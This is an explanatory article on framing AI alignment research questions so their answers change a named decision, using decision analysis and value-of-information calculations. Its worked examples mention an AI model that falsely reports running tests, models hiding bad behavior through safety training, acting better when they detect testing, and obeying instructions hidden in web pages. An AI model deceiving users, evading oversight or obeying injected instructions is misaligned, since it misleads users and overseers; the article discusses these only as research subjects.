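# Framing an alignment research question so that its answer changes a decision

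## What it means for a research question to bear on a decision

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people want, and how to tell whether they do. According to *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), the problem arises because a system can get better at reaching the goals its developers set without getting better at what they intended. The research takes many forms. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, sorts about 800 links, and its pages on evaluations list 34 papers on testing what models can do and 13 on how well they act without supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists methods for examining a model's internal workings, using some AI systems to oversee others, and watching the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also lists safety cases, which are arguments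 that a model is unlikely to get around the controls placed on it. Some of the research is pure theory, such as the mathematical framework and proofs in *Alignment via Generalization*.

A project can deliver any of these well without anyone acting differently afterwards. Karolina Sarek, in *How to do research that matters*, describes working as a researcher in universities, companies and nonprofits and seeing countless hours of work lead to no change of strategy. Medicine has the same problem. Ioannidis (2016), in *Why Most Clinical Research Is Not Useful*, called a clinical study useful if it can lead to a favorable change in decision making, alone or together with other evidence, which requires more than true findings. Ioannidis judged that most of the roughly one million papers from clinical trials fail this test, and that the cause is the studies' design rather than their results.

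A third case comes from business consulting. Luke Muehlhauser's *How to Measure Anything* (2013) summarizes a book of the same name by Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who analyzed about 20 large investments in information technology, each with 40 to 80 uncertain quantities. For the vast majority of those quantities, knowing more was worth nothing to the decision. The quantities that clients spent the most time measuring were usually among the least valuable to know. These are one consultant's own cases, so the proportions may not carry over to research, but researchers could easily do as these clients did and measure what they know how to measure.

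### The parts of a decision

The *Handbook of Decision Analysis* defines a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources. People can still change their minds, but only at a loss, such as the fee for canceling a contract. Under this definition, a laboratory director who comes to think well of a method has not made a decision until they assign engineers to it.

Suppose a safety team at an AI developer runs a monitor, a program that checks an AI agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. By the end of March, the team's leader has to choose between keeping this monitor and switching to one that also reads the agent's written reasoning. A decision needs someone to make it, options to choose from and a deadline, and this example has all three.

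The decision-maker here is the team leader. An organization's decision-makers are the people with the authority and responsibility to choose on its behalf, so "the field" and "society" do not qualify. In his memoir *Decision Analysis* (2002), Howard Raiffa, a founder of the discipline, recalls learning in his first research job to ask who the decision-makers were before giving any advice. Skipping that question can do harm, as Sarek illustrates with golden rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration found that the rice contained too little vitamin A to justify a nutrition claim on American labels, and headline writers then called it useless. But by Sarek's figure, a typical Southeast Asian eats 25 times as much rice as a typical American, and the amount was sufficient for a deficient child in Bangladesh. The finding, though correct for American labeling,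 was misleading for an Asian regulator deciding whether to approve the crop.

A decision also needs at least two options that are open in practice. Itana's *How to Measure Anything* (2019), a set of slides from a book club of university IT staff, lists Hubbard's requirements for a decision: realistic alternatives, uncertainty, possible bad consequences of a wrong choice, and someone to make the choice. If the new monitor cannot run on the developer's servers, the team leader has no decision to make about it this spring, however good it is.

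One of the options is the default, the one the decision-maker would take if the study were never done. Cassie Kozyrkov's *How to set up hypotheses*, in Towards Data Science, describes it as what you commit to doing if you get no more information, and illustrates it with an invitation to go out for the evening. Learning that a favorite band is playing changes the decision of someone who plans to stay on the couch unless there is good music, but not that of someone who already plans to go out unless it rains. Whether the news matters depends only on the default. The team leader's default is the existing monitor, so a study that confirms that it is better may be reassuring but will not alter the choice.

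It is easy to forget the date by which an answer is needed. In 1993, when doctors badly needed the answer, Ioannidis began a systematic review of the HIV drug zidovudine given on its own. A journal accepted the review in late 1994 and printed it in mid-1995. By then much more effective drug combinations had arrived, and the question had no value left. Similarly, a comparison of monitors that reaches the team leader in May is too late for the March decision, though it may still inform the next one.

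The last part of a decision is the decision-maker's beliefs about what each option leads to, which here means how many harmful actions each monitor would catch, how many false alarms it would raise, and what it would cost. Research affects a decision by changing these beliefs. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), however, a choice also depends on desires or values. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three aims that share the name "alignment": systems that reliably do their tasks, systems that do not worsen harmful social trends, and future systems that do not seize control from people. A method that stops models from making up facts serves the first aim and often the second. Someone devoted to the third may object to it, because it makes models more competent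 and a competent model with bad goals is more dangerous. Two funders could therefore believe the same result and move their money in opposite directions.

### When a question is decision-relevant

A question is decision-relevant when at least one plausible answer would make a named person or body choose something other than the default option.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, applied the idea to researchers choosing what to work on. An unknown quantity matters to them, even one they have no hope of influencing, if they would want to do different work depending on its value. The example is whether human-level AI is 5 or 50 years away. Cotton-Barratt also gave a formula for comparing two lines of work, each suited to one of the possible futures:

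ratio of the value of the work = odds ratio × leverage ratio

The odds ratio is how likely the first future is relative to the second. The leverage ratio is how much more good a given amount of work does in the first future, if that future comes about. Suppose a researcher thinks the 5-year future is half as likely as the 50-year one, but expects work to do three times as much good there because few others will have had time to do any. The product is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is above 1, so the researcher prepares for the short timeline. If a new forecasting study lowers the odds ratio to 0.4, the product falls to 1.2 and the researcher carries on as before, despite now thinking the short timeline less likely. If the study lowers the odds ratio to 0.1, the product falls to 0.3 and the researcher should switch to preparing for the long timeline.

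Ronja Lutz's *Learning to ask action-relevant questions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an early statement of the idea for students. It counts research as action-relevant if its output is "likely to influence further action in a meaningful way", and suggests imagining a world in which the question already has an answer, then asking what would be different there. While working among AI researchers in Oxford, Lutz had been wondering how science works, and a colleague asked which answer to that would be action-relevant. Lutz could think of none, but found it helped to ask in what ways science does *not* work. Each answer to the new question is a problem someone could try to fix.

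The definition needs the word "plausible" because almost any question has some conceivable answer that would change a choice. In another of Lutz's examples, a fire-prevention company could commission a survey of how scared Londoners are of house fires. Lutz could not see what either likely answer would change. A reader replied that it would matter a great deal if Londoners had no fear at all and took no precautions, but that hardly anyone expects to find this. Even if a study did find something its readers thought nearly impossible, they would probably take the result for a false positive and carry on, as *Rounding up the usual suspects*, a paper on bias in epidemiology, points out.

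Lutz adds that a question does not need a foreseeable application, and that foundational questions or early-stage projects may not have one. Researchers should then use the test as a habit of mind that guides their choice of question, without requiring every question to pass it. One commenter argued that curiosity leads people to important things better than explicit reasoning does, so justifying every question by its use could lose more than it gains. Lutz largely accepted this, and replied that some stages of research call for curiosity and others for focus. In medicine, Ioannidis similarly expects clinical studies to be useful but exempts "blue-sky" research, whose benefits may come decades later and in unpredictable ways.

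### Who can act on an alignment result

The decision-maker need not be powerful. The table gives invented but ordinary choices for the people and bodies that alignment results most often concern.

| Decision-maker | Choice | Default option | Result that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Which project to start next | Extend the current method to larger models | The method loses to a much simpler one on a small model |
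| Research team | Which monitor to use on AI agents | Keep the one that reads only actions | A monitor that also reads reasoning catches far more harm, with no more false alarms |
| AI developer | How to train the next model | Reuse the last model's training data | Part of that data teaches models to hide their mistakes |
| AI developer | Whether to release a finished model | Release on the planned day | The model obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages more often than its predecessor |
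| Funder | Whether to renew a grant program | Renew it | Two outside groups fail to reproduce the program's main finding |
| Government regulator | Which tests to require before release | Accept the developers' own tests | Models behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them |

The rows differ in how many steps separate a result from a decision. A researcher learns the outcome of an experiment the same afternoon and can act on it the next morning. A regulator acts only after other people have read the result, believed it and turned it into a rule that lawyers can apply, and any of these steps can fail. A project aimed at the bottom of the table therefore needs more than a good experiment. Sarek advises involving the decision-makers before the work begins by listing the candidate questions in a spreadsheet, asking each funder or partner organization to rate from 0 to 10 how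 useful an answer would be, and sorting the questions by score. These ratings are easy to collect, but a rater can give a high score without committing to act on the answer.

The top row matters for theory because the first person to act on a theoretical result is usually a researcher, either the one who produced it or another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat alignment as a question of generalization, asking whether a system that meets the requirements used in training will also meet requirements it has never encountered. They prove how much independent evaluation is needed for rigorous evidence of alignment across the requirements that someone has written down. They acknowledge that how to choose requirements that capture what people intend is still an open question. A developer might one day use their proof to decide how many tests to run, but a theorist can already use the open question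 to decide what to work on next.

### Important topics, surprising results and changed choices

Research on an important topic, or with a surprising result, does not necessarily change a decision, though researchers often defend their projects on these grounds.

Suppose a research group measures how often a popular chatbot deceives its users, and finds deception in 2 percent of conversations in English and 4 percent in Finnish. The topic is important, and the result is true, unexpected and reproduced by other groups. But the developer already filters every conversation in every language for deception, and the filter costs so little to run that the developer would keep it if the rate were anywhere above 0.1 percent. The training team already uses all the Finnish text it can get, and the group's grant fixes its next project. So nobody who could respond to the result does anything differently.

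In a different case, the developer plans to save money by switching the filter off next month for every language except English, because it believes deception in other languages is too rare to matter. The same 4 percent result, from the same experiment, now stops the plan. The topic and the measurement haven't changed, so whether a result bears on a decision depends on what someone was about to do as well as on the result. The research group could have learned which case it was in by asking the developer before starting the experiment.

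A dull result can also change a decision. If a study finds that two monitors catch the same number of harmful actions, few people will want to read it, but a team about to buy the more expensive one will cancel the order.

The methods for finding such questions come from three places. Teachers of academic writing supplied a sentence template that requires researchers to state what the answer is for. Decision analysis supplied a way to estimate the value of information, meaning how much better a choice should turn out with an answer than without one. The field grew out of work that Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published in 1961, and Ronald Howard independently named it in 1966. The search for cruxes, the beliefs that would change a person's conclusion if they proved false, comes from the rationality community, a network of people around the website LessWrong who study how to reason better.

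## Writing the question in a form that names the choice

The three-part sentence template comes from *The Craft of Research* (Booth, Colomb and Williams, 2008), a handbook for students, which tells anyone starting a project to fill it in.

| Part | Opening words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | I am studying … | the disappearance of large mammals from North America |
| Question | because I want to find out … | whether early hunters wiped them out |
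| Significance | in order to help my reader understand … | whether those peoples lived in harmony with nature or damaged it |

Booth and colleagues want the topic to contain a noun that comes from a verb, such as "conflict" or "contribution". They check a topic by turning it into a full sentence. "The history of commercial aviation" becomes "Commercial aviation has a history", which gives a researcher nothing to investigate. The military's contribution to developing the DC-3 airliner becomes a claim that the military helped develop the plane, and a researcher can look for evidence of that.

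To complete the question, writers have to admit there is something they do not know. The question also limits the work, because a researcher with only a topic can keep collecting data without knowing when they have enough.

The significance is the answer to a reader who asks "So what?" It must be a second, more important question that the first helps to answer. For example, readers who do not care about mammoths may still care about how people have treated nature.

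### Understanding something and doing something

Booth and colleagues distinguish practical problems, which people solve by acting, from conceptual problems, which they solve by answering a question. A practical problem is a condition in the world that harms or inconveniences someone, such as a flat tire that makes a driver miss dinner. A conceptual problem is a gap in knowledge that keeps people from understanding something more important.

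The significance line shows whether a project is pure research, which aims only to know something, or applied research, which aims to do something. Counting stars to learn whether the universe will expand forever is pure research. Measuring how much the atmosphere distorts starlight, so that astronomers can correct readings from ground-based telescopes, is applied research.

Some researchers attach a practical use to a conceptual question to make it look more important. In an example from Booth and colleagues, someone studying how nineteenth-century politicians used stories about the battle of the Alamo adds that the work will protect people from unscrupulous politicians. Booth and colleagues test such a link by asking whether readers who had that goal would think the answer let them reach it. Astronomers would probably say yes for a question about the distortion of starlight, but voters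 would find the Alamo link a stretch. If a conceptual question might still have a use, they advise adding a fourth line for a "potential practical application" and saving it for the paper's conclusion.

A writer can fill in the whole template without naming a decision. The significance line needs only "helping readers understand," which almost any true finding does. The study of a chatbot's deception in English and Finnish would fit the template, even though it changed nothing because the developer already filtered every conversation. The optional fourth line doesn't require a decision either. *Articulating Your Research Project*, a Brandeis University handout based on the book, gives a sample practical application in which readers might better understand an event's significance in history.

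The applied version comes closer because it mentions people who will do something, but it leaves out what they would do otherwise. One of the book's examples has most of the parts of a decision. A lobbying group presses a politician to oppose gun control, and the politician orders a survey to see how many votes they would lose by refusing. Most constituents turn out to support gun control, so the politician can refuse. But the template has no blank for the politician's options or for the survey result that would have made the politician give in.

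### Adding the choice to the template

The extended template below is this reference's own synthesis. It keeps the topic and the question, and replaces the reader's understanding with the parts of a decision:

> I am studying [topic] to find out [question], so that [decision-maker] can choose between [options] by [date]. Without an answer, they would [default option]. They would switch if [answer].

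Environmental regulators have planned measurements in a similar way for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidance for the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2000) recommends a way to plan a study when the data will be used to choose between two opposing conditions. In an earlier seven-step version, as listed by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, planners identify the decision in step two, develop a decision rule in step five, and work out how to collect the data only in step seven. A standard from the standards organization ASTM uses the term "action level" for the number that makes a decision-maker choose one action over another. For drinking water, it can be the legal maximum for a contaminant. The last blank of the extended template serves the same purpose, though the answer need not be a number.

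Training programs for alignment researchers usually ask instead for a theory of change, the steps by which a project is supposed to lead to a better outcome. *Research Plan* (2024) contains the instructions for the summer cohort of MATS, an AI safety research fellowship. Graders could award up to 40 of 100 points for the theory of change, 40 for planned activities and outputs, and 20 for the account of the danger the project addressed. AI Safety Camp's proposal template asks how the project would reduce risk if it succeeded. Applicants can answer well on both forms without naming anyone who has a choice to make. Both forms ask what could go wrong with the project, but a study can go to plan and still leave the default option in place. The extended template makes applicants consider that case by requiring them to say which answer would make the decision-maker switch.

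*Theory of Change Facilitating Questions* (2019), by Sustainability Research Effectiveness, comes closer because it includes the question of who will behave differently as a result of the research, and why. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* goes further and pairs each answer with an action. One of its questions is how difficult alignment will be. If there were good arguments that it will be very hard and will take heroic coordination, funders could pay to spread those arguments and promote cooperation. If there were good arguments that it won't be very hard, funders could help the countries and laboratories most likely to make wise decisions about powerful AI to move faster. These actions are nearly opposite, so the answer would matter a great deal to a funder.

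### Rewriting "I study deception in language models"

Suppose an AI developer has a finished model that sometimes deceives its users, for instance by reporting that it ran a test on some code when it did not. The developer can ship the model now, or first add a training stage meant to reduce deception, which would delay the launch. One of the developer's researchers starts from this sentence:

> I study deception in language models.

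As a full sentence, the topic becomes "Language models deceive", which everyone at the company knows. Adding a noun of action and a question gives the researcher something to find out:

> I am studying the effect of a new training stage on deception because I want to find out whether it makes the model deceive less.

The researcher then adds "in order to help readers understand how training affects honesty". This completes the original template, and the project could begin.

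To fill in the extended template, the researcher has to find out who will decide. It is the head of releases, who must choose by the end of June and currently plans to ship the model without the extra stage. When the researcher asks why, the head explains that the team that built the stage has already measured that it works on the coding tasks in its training data. But the head suspects that the model has only learned to be honest about code, and most customers will use it for other things, such as summarizing contracts. Another experiment on coding tasks could therefore answer the researcher's question with a clear yes, and the model would still ship without the stage.

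The example is invented, but the head's doubt is reasonable. Perez, in *How I select alignment research projects*, describes a project at the AI developer Anthropic which found that safety training in some cases fails to remove bad behavior that a model hides. The researcher rewrites the question to address the doubt:

> I am studying a training stage meant to reduce deception because I want to find out whether its effect holds on tasks unlike the training tasks, so that the head of releases can decide by the end of June whether to ship the model now or add the stage first. The head would ship now without an answer, but would add the stage if the effect holds.

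The question is much narrower than the one the researcher began with, and journal editors might find it less interesting. It also leaves two things unsettled. The researcher still has to pick tasks that represent what customers will do, and the head can't say how much of the effect must survive until someone quantifies the cost of a delay and the harm from deception.

### Planning first or experimenting first

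*11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) gives an informal checklist that Dane Sherburn, a former MATS scholar, uses to compare projects. The first question is whether there is a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, preferably with an estimate in "microdooms", or one-in-a-million chances of doom. Another is whether Sherburn can explain the research question in a few sentences. Most of the rest concern how the work will go: whether a mentor can help, whether feedback will arrive within the first day or week, whether experiments would be much faster with existing models than with newly trained ones, and how easy the project would be to quit.

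The heuristic closest to decision-relevance is to spend a few minutes imagining the possible results before starting. Sherburn asks "are there scenarios where I actually update?", or whether the likely result is already known. This check would have ruled out another test of the training stage on coding tasks, because everyone involved expects it to succeed. A project that fails the check is unlikely to change anyone's choice, since a result that changes no beliefs gives nobody a reason to act differently.

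A result can surprise the researcher without changing any decision. For example, the researcher might be amazed to learn how the model represents a lie internally, while the head of releases still ships the model on the planned day. It helps to imagine each possible result from the decision-maker's side too, and ask what the head of releases would do after learning it.

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, starts some projects from a problem, but often starts from a technique that seems to be working or a result that looks interesting. In some of the latter cases, Perez works out the theory of change during the project. For example, Perez might wonder how a model would answer a certain question, try it, and find a way to measure whether models know that someone is testing them. After about a day of experiments, Perez writes up the results and the motivation, sends the document to colleagues,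 and uses their comments to decide whether to continue.

The main argument for experimenting first is that a wrong guess wastes little time when a test takes a few hours or a few messages to a model. A first result also gives colleagues something specific to judge, while an abstract direction may be hard to discuss. Experiments can also lead to projects that nobody would have planned. Perez was paying a contractor to write questions that test models for bad tendencies, and each round took about a week. Over one weekend, Perez got a language model to write hundreds of such tests, and then made this the main project. Booth and colleagues, who teach planning, allow for late discoveries too. They write that many researchers, at times including themselves, can't complete the significance line until they have finished a first draft. They also mention a researcher who wondered why spilled coffee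 dries in a ring and ended up with findings that paint manufacturers valued.

Planning first makes more sense when experiments are slow. Perez treats it as a red flag if one round takes more than a day or the first experiment takes a month to set up. Planning also helps when researchers are unsure what would be worth showing, because no experiment can settle that. Before the project on hidden behavior, Perez's colleague Evan Hubinger spent about a week considering what kind of deliberately flawed model the team should build. Perez adds that starting from experiments will probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor can point them in a good direction. Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change*, a guide for students, recommends writing the plan at the beginning, partly because a written plan is easier to improve as new information arrives.

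One reader of the interview objected that Perez's approach leads to mediocre projects that someone else would probably have done anyway and that are unlikely to change how people think or what they build. Perez replied that the approach suits people who believe some existing research programs are promising and short of people, and is wrong for those who don't. This is a disagreement about the state of the field, which a template cannot resolve.

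For a single project, the order can depend on how long the study takes. In the training-stage example, the researcher could spend an afternoon trying the model on a dozen contracts before speaking to anyone, and would then have results to show the head of releases. A six-week study should wait until the head has said what would change the plan.

### Completed templates with no decision behind them

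A well-written plan is weak evidence of a good project. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares fellows' research plan grades with their mentors' ratings in three cohorts of 72 to 98 fellows. The rank correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Plan grades correlated with later publication at between −0.03 and 0.08. Neither outcome measures whether anyone acted on the research, and the graders may have been looking for something that mentors do not rate. The extended template might do better, but a researcher can still fill it in fluently and be wrong about the decision.

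Some researchers invent the decision after they have the results. Someone who has measured how often models bluff in board games may write that the findings "inform release decisions", although no release ever depended on them. Writing a research plan midway through a project can encourage this, because by then the researcher has good reason to defend the work already under way. In its winter 2023–24 program, MATS required research plans halfway through the research phase, and many scholars reused parts of them in grant applications. Researchers can guard against this by writing down, before the main experiment, which answer would change the decision-maker's choice. If they discover a use later, they can present it as a potential application.

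In other cases the decision is real but nobody has asked the decision-maker about it. Booth and colleagues point out that readers judge a problem by how it affects them, not by how it affects the researcher. The head of releases might have worried that the training stage makes the model refuse harmless requests. A researcher who guessed wrongly at that concern would have produced a careful study of deception on unfamiliar tasks, and the model would still have shipped without the stage. Like Sarek, Stanford University's *Unlocking Research Potential* recommends consulting people while the project is still being designed.

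A decision-maker who has already chosen is harder to notice. The head of releases may have promised the model to a large customer for June and still encourage the study, because a finding that the stage fails on other tasks would help defend the launch. Asking whether the study would be useful won't reveal this, since the head can sincerely answer yes. The researcher should ask which result would delay the launch, and whether the head can still delay it. If no result would, the researcher can aim the study at the next model's release or find someone else who hasn't decided yet.

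## Working out what an answer is worth before starting

Even a study that the head of releases would act on can take more resources than it is worth. A researcher can check this in advance by estimating the value of information.

Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) applies utility theory and subjective probability to the economics of sampling. A typical problem is how many items in a shipment a buyer should test before accepting it. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Howard asked what a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an uncertain quantity. He argued that probabilities alone cannot determine the price, because it also depends on what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose.

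The calculation needs costs and benefits in a common unit, such as $10,000. Suppose the extra training stage costs 30 units, including the cost of delaying the launch. If its effect generalizes from the coding tasks to customers' tasks, the stage prevents deception that would cost 60 units. If not, it has no benefit. The head of releases puts the chance that it generalizes at 40 percent. Adding the stage is then worth 0.4 × 60 − 30 = −6 units on average, compared with 0 for shipping now, so shipping now is the default.

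Health services put a price on illness, and a company could do something similar with deception, though the price may feel arbitrary. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of NICE, which judges whether treatments in the UK are cost-effective and pays around £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of life in full health. The head of releases could ask what the company would pay to prevent a thousand false reports of finished work.

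### The value of a perfect answer

A perfect study would tell the head for certain whether the effect generalizes before the head chooses. There is a 40 percent chance that the answer is yes, in which case the head adds the stage and gains 60 − 30 = 30 units. Otherwise the head ships now and gains nothing. The average gain is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 0 = 12 units. Shipping without the study gains 0, so the perfect answer is worth 12 units, and no study of this question can be worth more.

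The general formula for the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is:

EVPI = Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ V(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · V(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world (the effect generalizes, or it doesn't), and p(s) is the probability the decision-maker gives it today. An option is written a, and V(a, s) is the value of taking that option in that state. Σₛ means summing over all states, and maxₐ means taking the option with the highest value. In the first term the decision-maker learns the state and then picks the best option for it, while in the second they have to pick one option for all states.

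### The value of a real study

The researcher's study will sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose it is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the effect generalizes. In 100 situations like this one, the effect would generalize in 40, and the study would correctly report that in 32. In the other 60, the study would wrongly report that the effect generalizes in 12. So 32 of the 44 positive results, or 73 percent, would be correct.

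After a positive result, adding the stage is worth about 0.73 × 60 − 30, or 13.6 units, so the head adds it. After a negative result, the chance that the effect generalizes is only 8 in 56, or 14 percent, so the head ships as planned. Positive results come up 44 percent of the time, so the study is worth 0.44 × 13.6, or about 6 units, which is half the value of a perfect answer.

The formula for the expected value of sample information (EVSI) differs from the first one only in that the decision-maker learns a study result, x, instead of the true state:

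EVSI = Σₓ p(x) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | x) · V(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · V(a, s)

The probability of getting result x is p(x), and the probability of state s given that result is p(s | x). Bayes' rule gives p(s | x) = p(x | s) · p(s) / p(x), where p(x | s) is the probability of getting result x if s is the true state. In the example, p(x | s) is 0.8 for a correct result and 0.2 for a wrong one.

Suppose the study is right only 60 percent of the time. It would give 24 true positives and 24 false ones, so a positive result would raise the chance that the effect generalizes from 40 to 50 percent. At 50 percent the stage is worth 0.5 × 60 − 30 = 0, no better than shipping now. The head would learn something about the stage but have no reason to change the plan, so the study is worth 0 units.

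The formula gives a value of zero whenever no result can change the choice. If one option is best after every possible result, the decision-maker always takes it, and the first term is the average value of that option. The updated probabilities, averaged over all possible results, equal the original probabilities, so the first term equals the second and the difference is zero. The difference is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore a result. A result worth zero for this choice could still be valuable to someone facing a different one.

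If the study that is right 80 percent of the time costs 4 units, subtracting that cost leaves a gain of 2. Jackson and colleagues call this difference the expected net benefit of sampling, and suggest choosing the sample size that makes it largest.

The calculation so far assumes that the head of releases will act on the result. If there is only an even chance of that, perhaps because the sales team may already have promised a launch date, the value of the study falls from 6 units to 3. The study still costs 4 units, so it is not worth doing.

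One more release could reverse this conclusion. Jackson and colleagues explain that analysts in medicine multiply the benefit per person by the number of people the decision will affect, now and later. If the developer will face the same choice with its next model, and the result will still apply, the study is worth 3 units for each model, or 6 in total.

### How the value moves with the starting belief

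The stage is worth adding if its effect has more than a 50 percent chance of generalizing, because at 50 percent the expected benefit (0.5 × 60) equals the cost of 30. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs, assuming again that the head will act on the result and leaving out the cost of the study.

| Chance that the effect generalizes | Average value of adding the stage | Default option | Value of a perfect answer | Value of a study that is right 80% of the time |
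|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −24 | Ship now | 3 | 0 |
| 20% | −18 | Ship now | 6 | 0 |
| 30% | −12 | Ship now | 9 | 3 |
| 40% | −6 | Ship now | 12 | 6 |
| 50% | 0 | Either | 15 | 9 |
| 60% | 6 | Add the stage | 12 | 6 |
| 70% | 12 | Add the stage | 9 | 3 |
| 80% | 18 | Add the stage | 6 | 0 |
| 90% | 24 | Add the stage | 3 | 0 |

Information is worth most when the decision-maker is unsure which option to choose. If the head initially puts the chance at 10 percent, a positive result raises it only to 31 percent, and the model ships anyway. A study that is right 95 percent of the time would raise it to 68 percent and would be worth something. So changing a confident decision-maker's mind takes a more accurate study, which may cost more than the 3 units a perfect answer is worth.

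Uncertainty about a quantity doesn't always make a decision uncertain. The tutorial by Jackson and colleagues uses a simple model to estimate how many strokes a region would avoid each year if it halved air pollution from transport, and the 95 percent interval runs from 118 to 806. If the region's government would adopt the policy to prevent any number of strokes above 100 a year, a more precise estimate would almost certainly not change its decision, even though an epidemiologist might well want to narrow such a wide range.

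GiveWell, an organization that looks for cost-effective charities, compares them with GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how much a funder choosing among GiveWell's charities would gain from knowing GiveDirectly's true cost-effectiveness. The estimated gain is so small that a study costing one dollar would be justified only if at least $7 trillion in donations were at stake.

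Learning GiveDirectly's exact cost-effectiveness is worth so little because GiveWell recommends the other charities only if they look about ten times as cost-effective. The figure is uncertain, but almost none of its plausible values would put GiveDirectly ahead of, say, the Against Malaria Foundation, so learning it probably wouldn't change where the funder gives.

One commenter agreed with this conclusion but thought the calculation confused confidence within an argument with confidence in the argument itself. The figure of 7 trillion holds only if the model is right, and the chance of a mistake in the model is much greater than one in a trillion. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error large enough to hide that GiveDirectly is the better choice, that chance would account for nearly all the value of checking. The value might still be small, but the calculation is not a reliable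 estimate of how small.

### Weakly grounded beliefs

Two people can both give a claim a 40 percent chance on very different grounds. In *The Moral Value of Information*, a 2017 talk, Askell argues that this difference affects the value of getting more information. Askell calls a belief resilient if new evidence would hardly move it. Someone with an untested coin, which could be biased either way, should give heads a 50 percent chance on the next flip. So should someone who has flipped a coin a million times and seen heads about half the time. But if every degree of bias in the untested coin is equally likely at the start, one head raises the chance of another to two-thirds, while one more head on the tested coin changes almost nothing.

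Askell applies this to two diseases that doctors cannot tell apart. Drug A gives patients with the first disease ten more years of life and does nothing for the second. Drug B does the reverse. A patient is equally likely to have either disease, so each drug adds five years on average, and large trials have confirmed this. A new drug, C, has had one promising trial. Doctors think C is equally likely to give everyone two more years or ten, an average of six. All three drugs cost $100. Doctors should prescribe drug C if they go by the averages.

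A further trial for $5,000 would show which of the two figures is right. If C adds ten years, doctors keep prescribing it and nothing is gained from the trial. If C adds two, they go back to A or B, and each patient gains three years. The trial is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 years per future patient. Askell concludes that it beats spending the money on treatment if there are more than 2,000 patients, but the threshold from these numbers is much lower. Spending $5,000 on drug C would treat 50 people and add 300 years of life, and the trial would match that with 200 future patients. Another trial of A or B would be worth almost nothing, because doctors already know what those drugs do.

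Askell concludes that, contrary to a common intuition, donors choosing between two projects with similar expected benefits should often prefer the one with less evidence behind it. GiveWell complained in 2016 that expected-value calculations don't penalize wild guesses. Askell replies that evidence does matter to such calculations, but that a lack of it can be a reason to invest, because the investment also produces knowledge.

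The argument depends on there being later choices to improve and something better to switch to. The uncertainty must also be large enough to cross the threshold where the choice changes. If the pessimistic estimate for drug C had been five and a half years, doctors would have kept prescribing it whatever the trial found, and the trial would have been worth nothing even though the evidence for C was just as thin. Similarly, GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness is uncertain, but not by enough to change the choice.

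How much the new study is worth to the head of releases depends on where the 40 percent came from. If it is a hunch, a first test on customers' tasks could change it a lot. If it summarizes the mixed results of 20 careful tests on such tasks, another test of the same kind will barely change it, and the assumed value of 6 units would be too high.

### Which part of the project to do first

The same reasoning can help a researcher order the tasks within a project. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, used to start with the easiest parts. Often he then found a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and had to abandon the whole plan, including the work he had already done. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, he recommends starting with the task that gives the most information per unit of time, which is usually the one with the highest chance of failure per unit of time.

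Suppose the study of the training stage can go ahead only if two tasks succeed. Task A is to get permission to use customers' contracts, which takes 1 week and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Task B is to build an automatic score for deception that agrees with human graders, which takes 4 weeks and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the researcher starts with B, there is a 60 percent chance that it fails and A can be skipped, so the work takes 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.4 weeks on average. Starting with A takes 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 weeks on average.

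To get the general rule, write t for the time each task takes and p for its chance of success. Starting with B is quicker on average if

t_B + p_B · t_A < t_A + p_A · t_B, which is the same as (1 − p_B) / t_B > (1 − p_A) / t_A.

Each side of the second inequality is a task's chance of failure divided by the time it takes. This is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15 per week for B and 0.1 / 1 = 0.10 for A, so B goes first. A would go first if B had more than a 60 percent chance of success or took more than six weeks. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Mitten, Boothroyd and Kadane each found an equivalent rule in different settings between 1960 and 1969.

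The calculation assumes that the researcher finds out about a failure only at the end of a task. Steinhardt also gives a version in which a failure can show up at any moment, at a constant rate of −ln(p) / t. The two versions can disagree, as in one of Steinhardt's examples, where an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a hard one takes 4 hours and succeeds 40 percent of the time. Doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average, while doing the hard task first saves 18, so the first version favors starting with the easy task. The failure rates are 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the second version favors starting with the hard task. Neither assumption is quite true of real work. Steinhardt says the numbers in these examples are made up, and reports being off by about 30 percent on average when estimating how long a task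 will take, even after practice.

In the contracts example, the right order saves only a fifth of a week. The researcher can save more by de-risking, Steinhardt's term for looking for a quick way to find out whether a task is feasible before trying to complete it. The researcher could spend two days scoring a few dozen summaries by hand to see whether human graders agree with one another. Suppose this exposes half of the cases in which task B would fail. The researcher then has a 30 percent chance of stopping after two days, and the average time falls from 4.4 weeks to 3.6.

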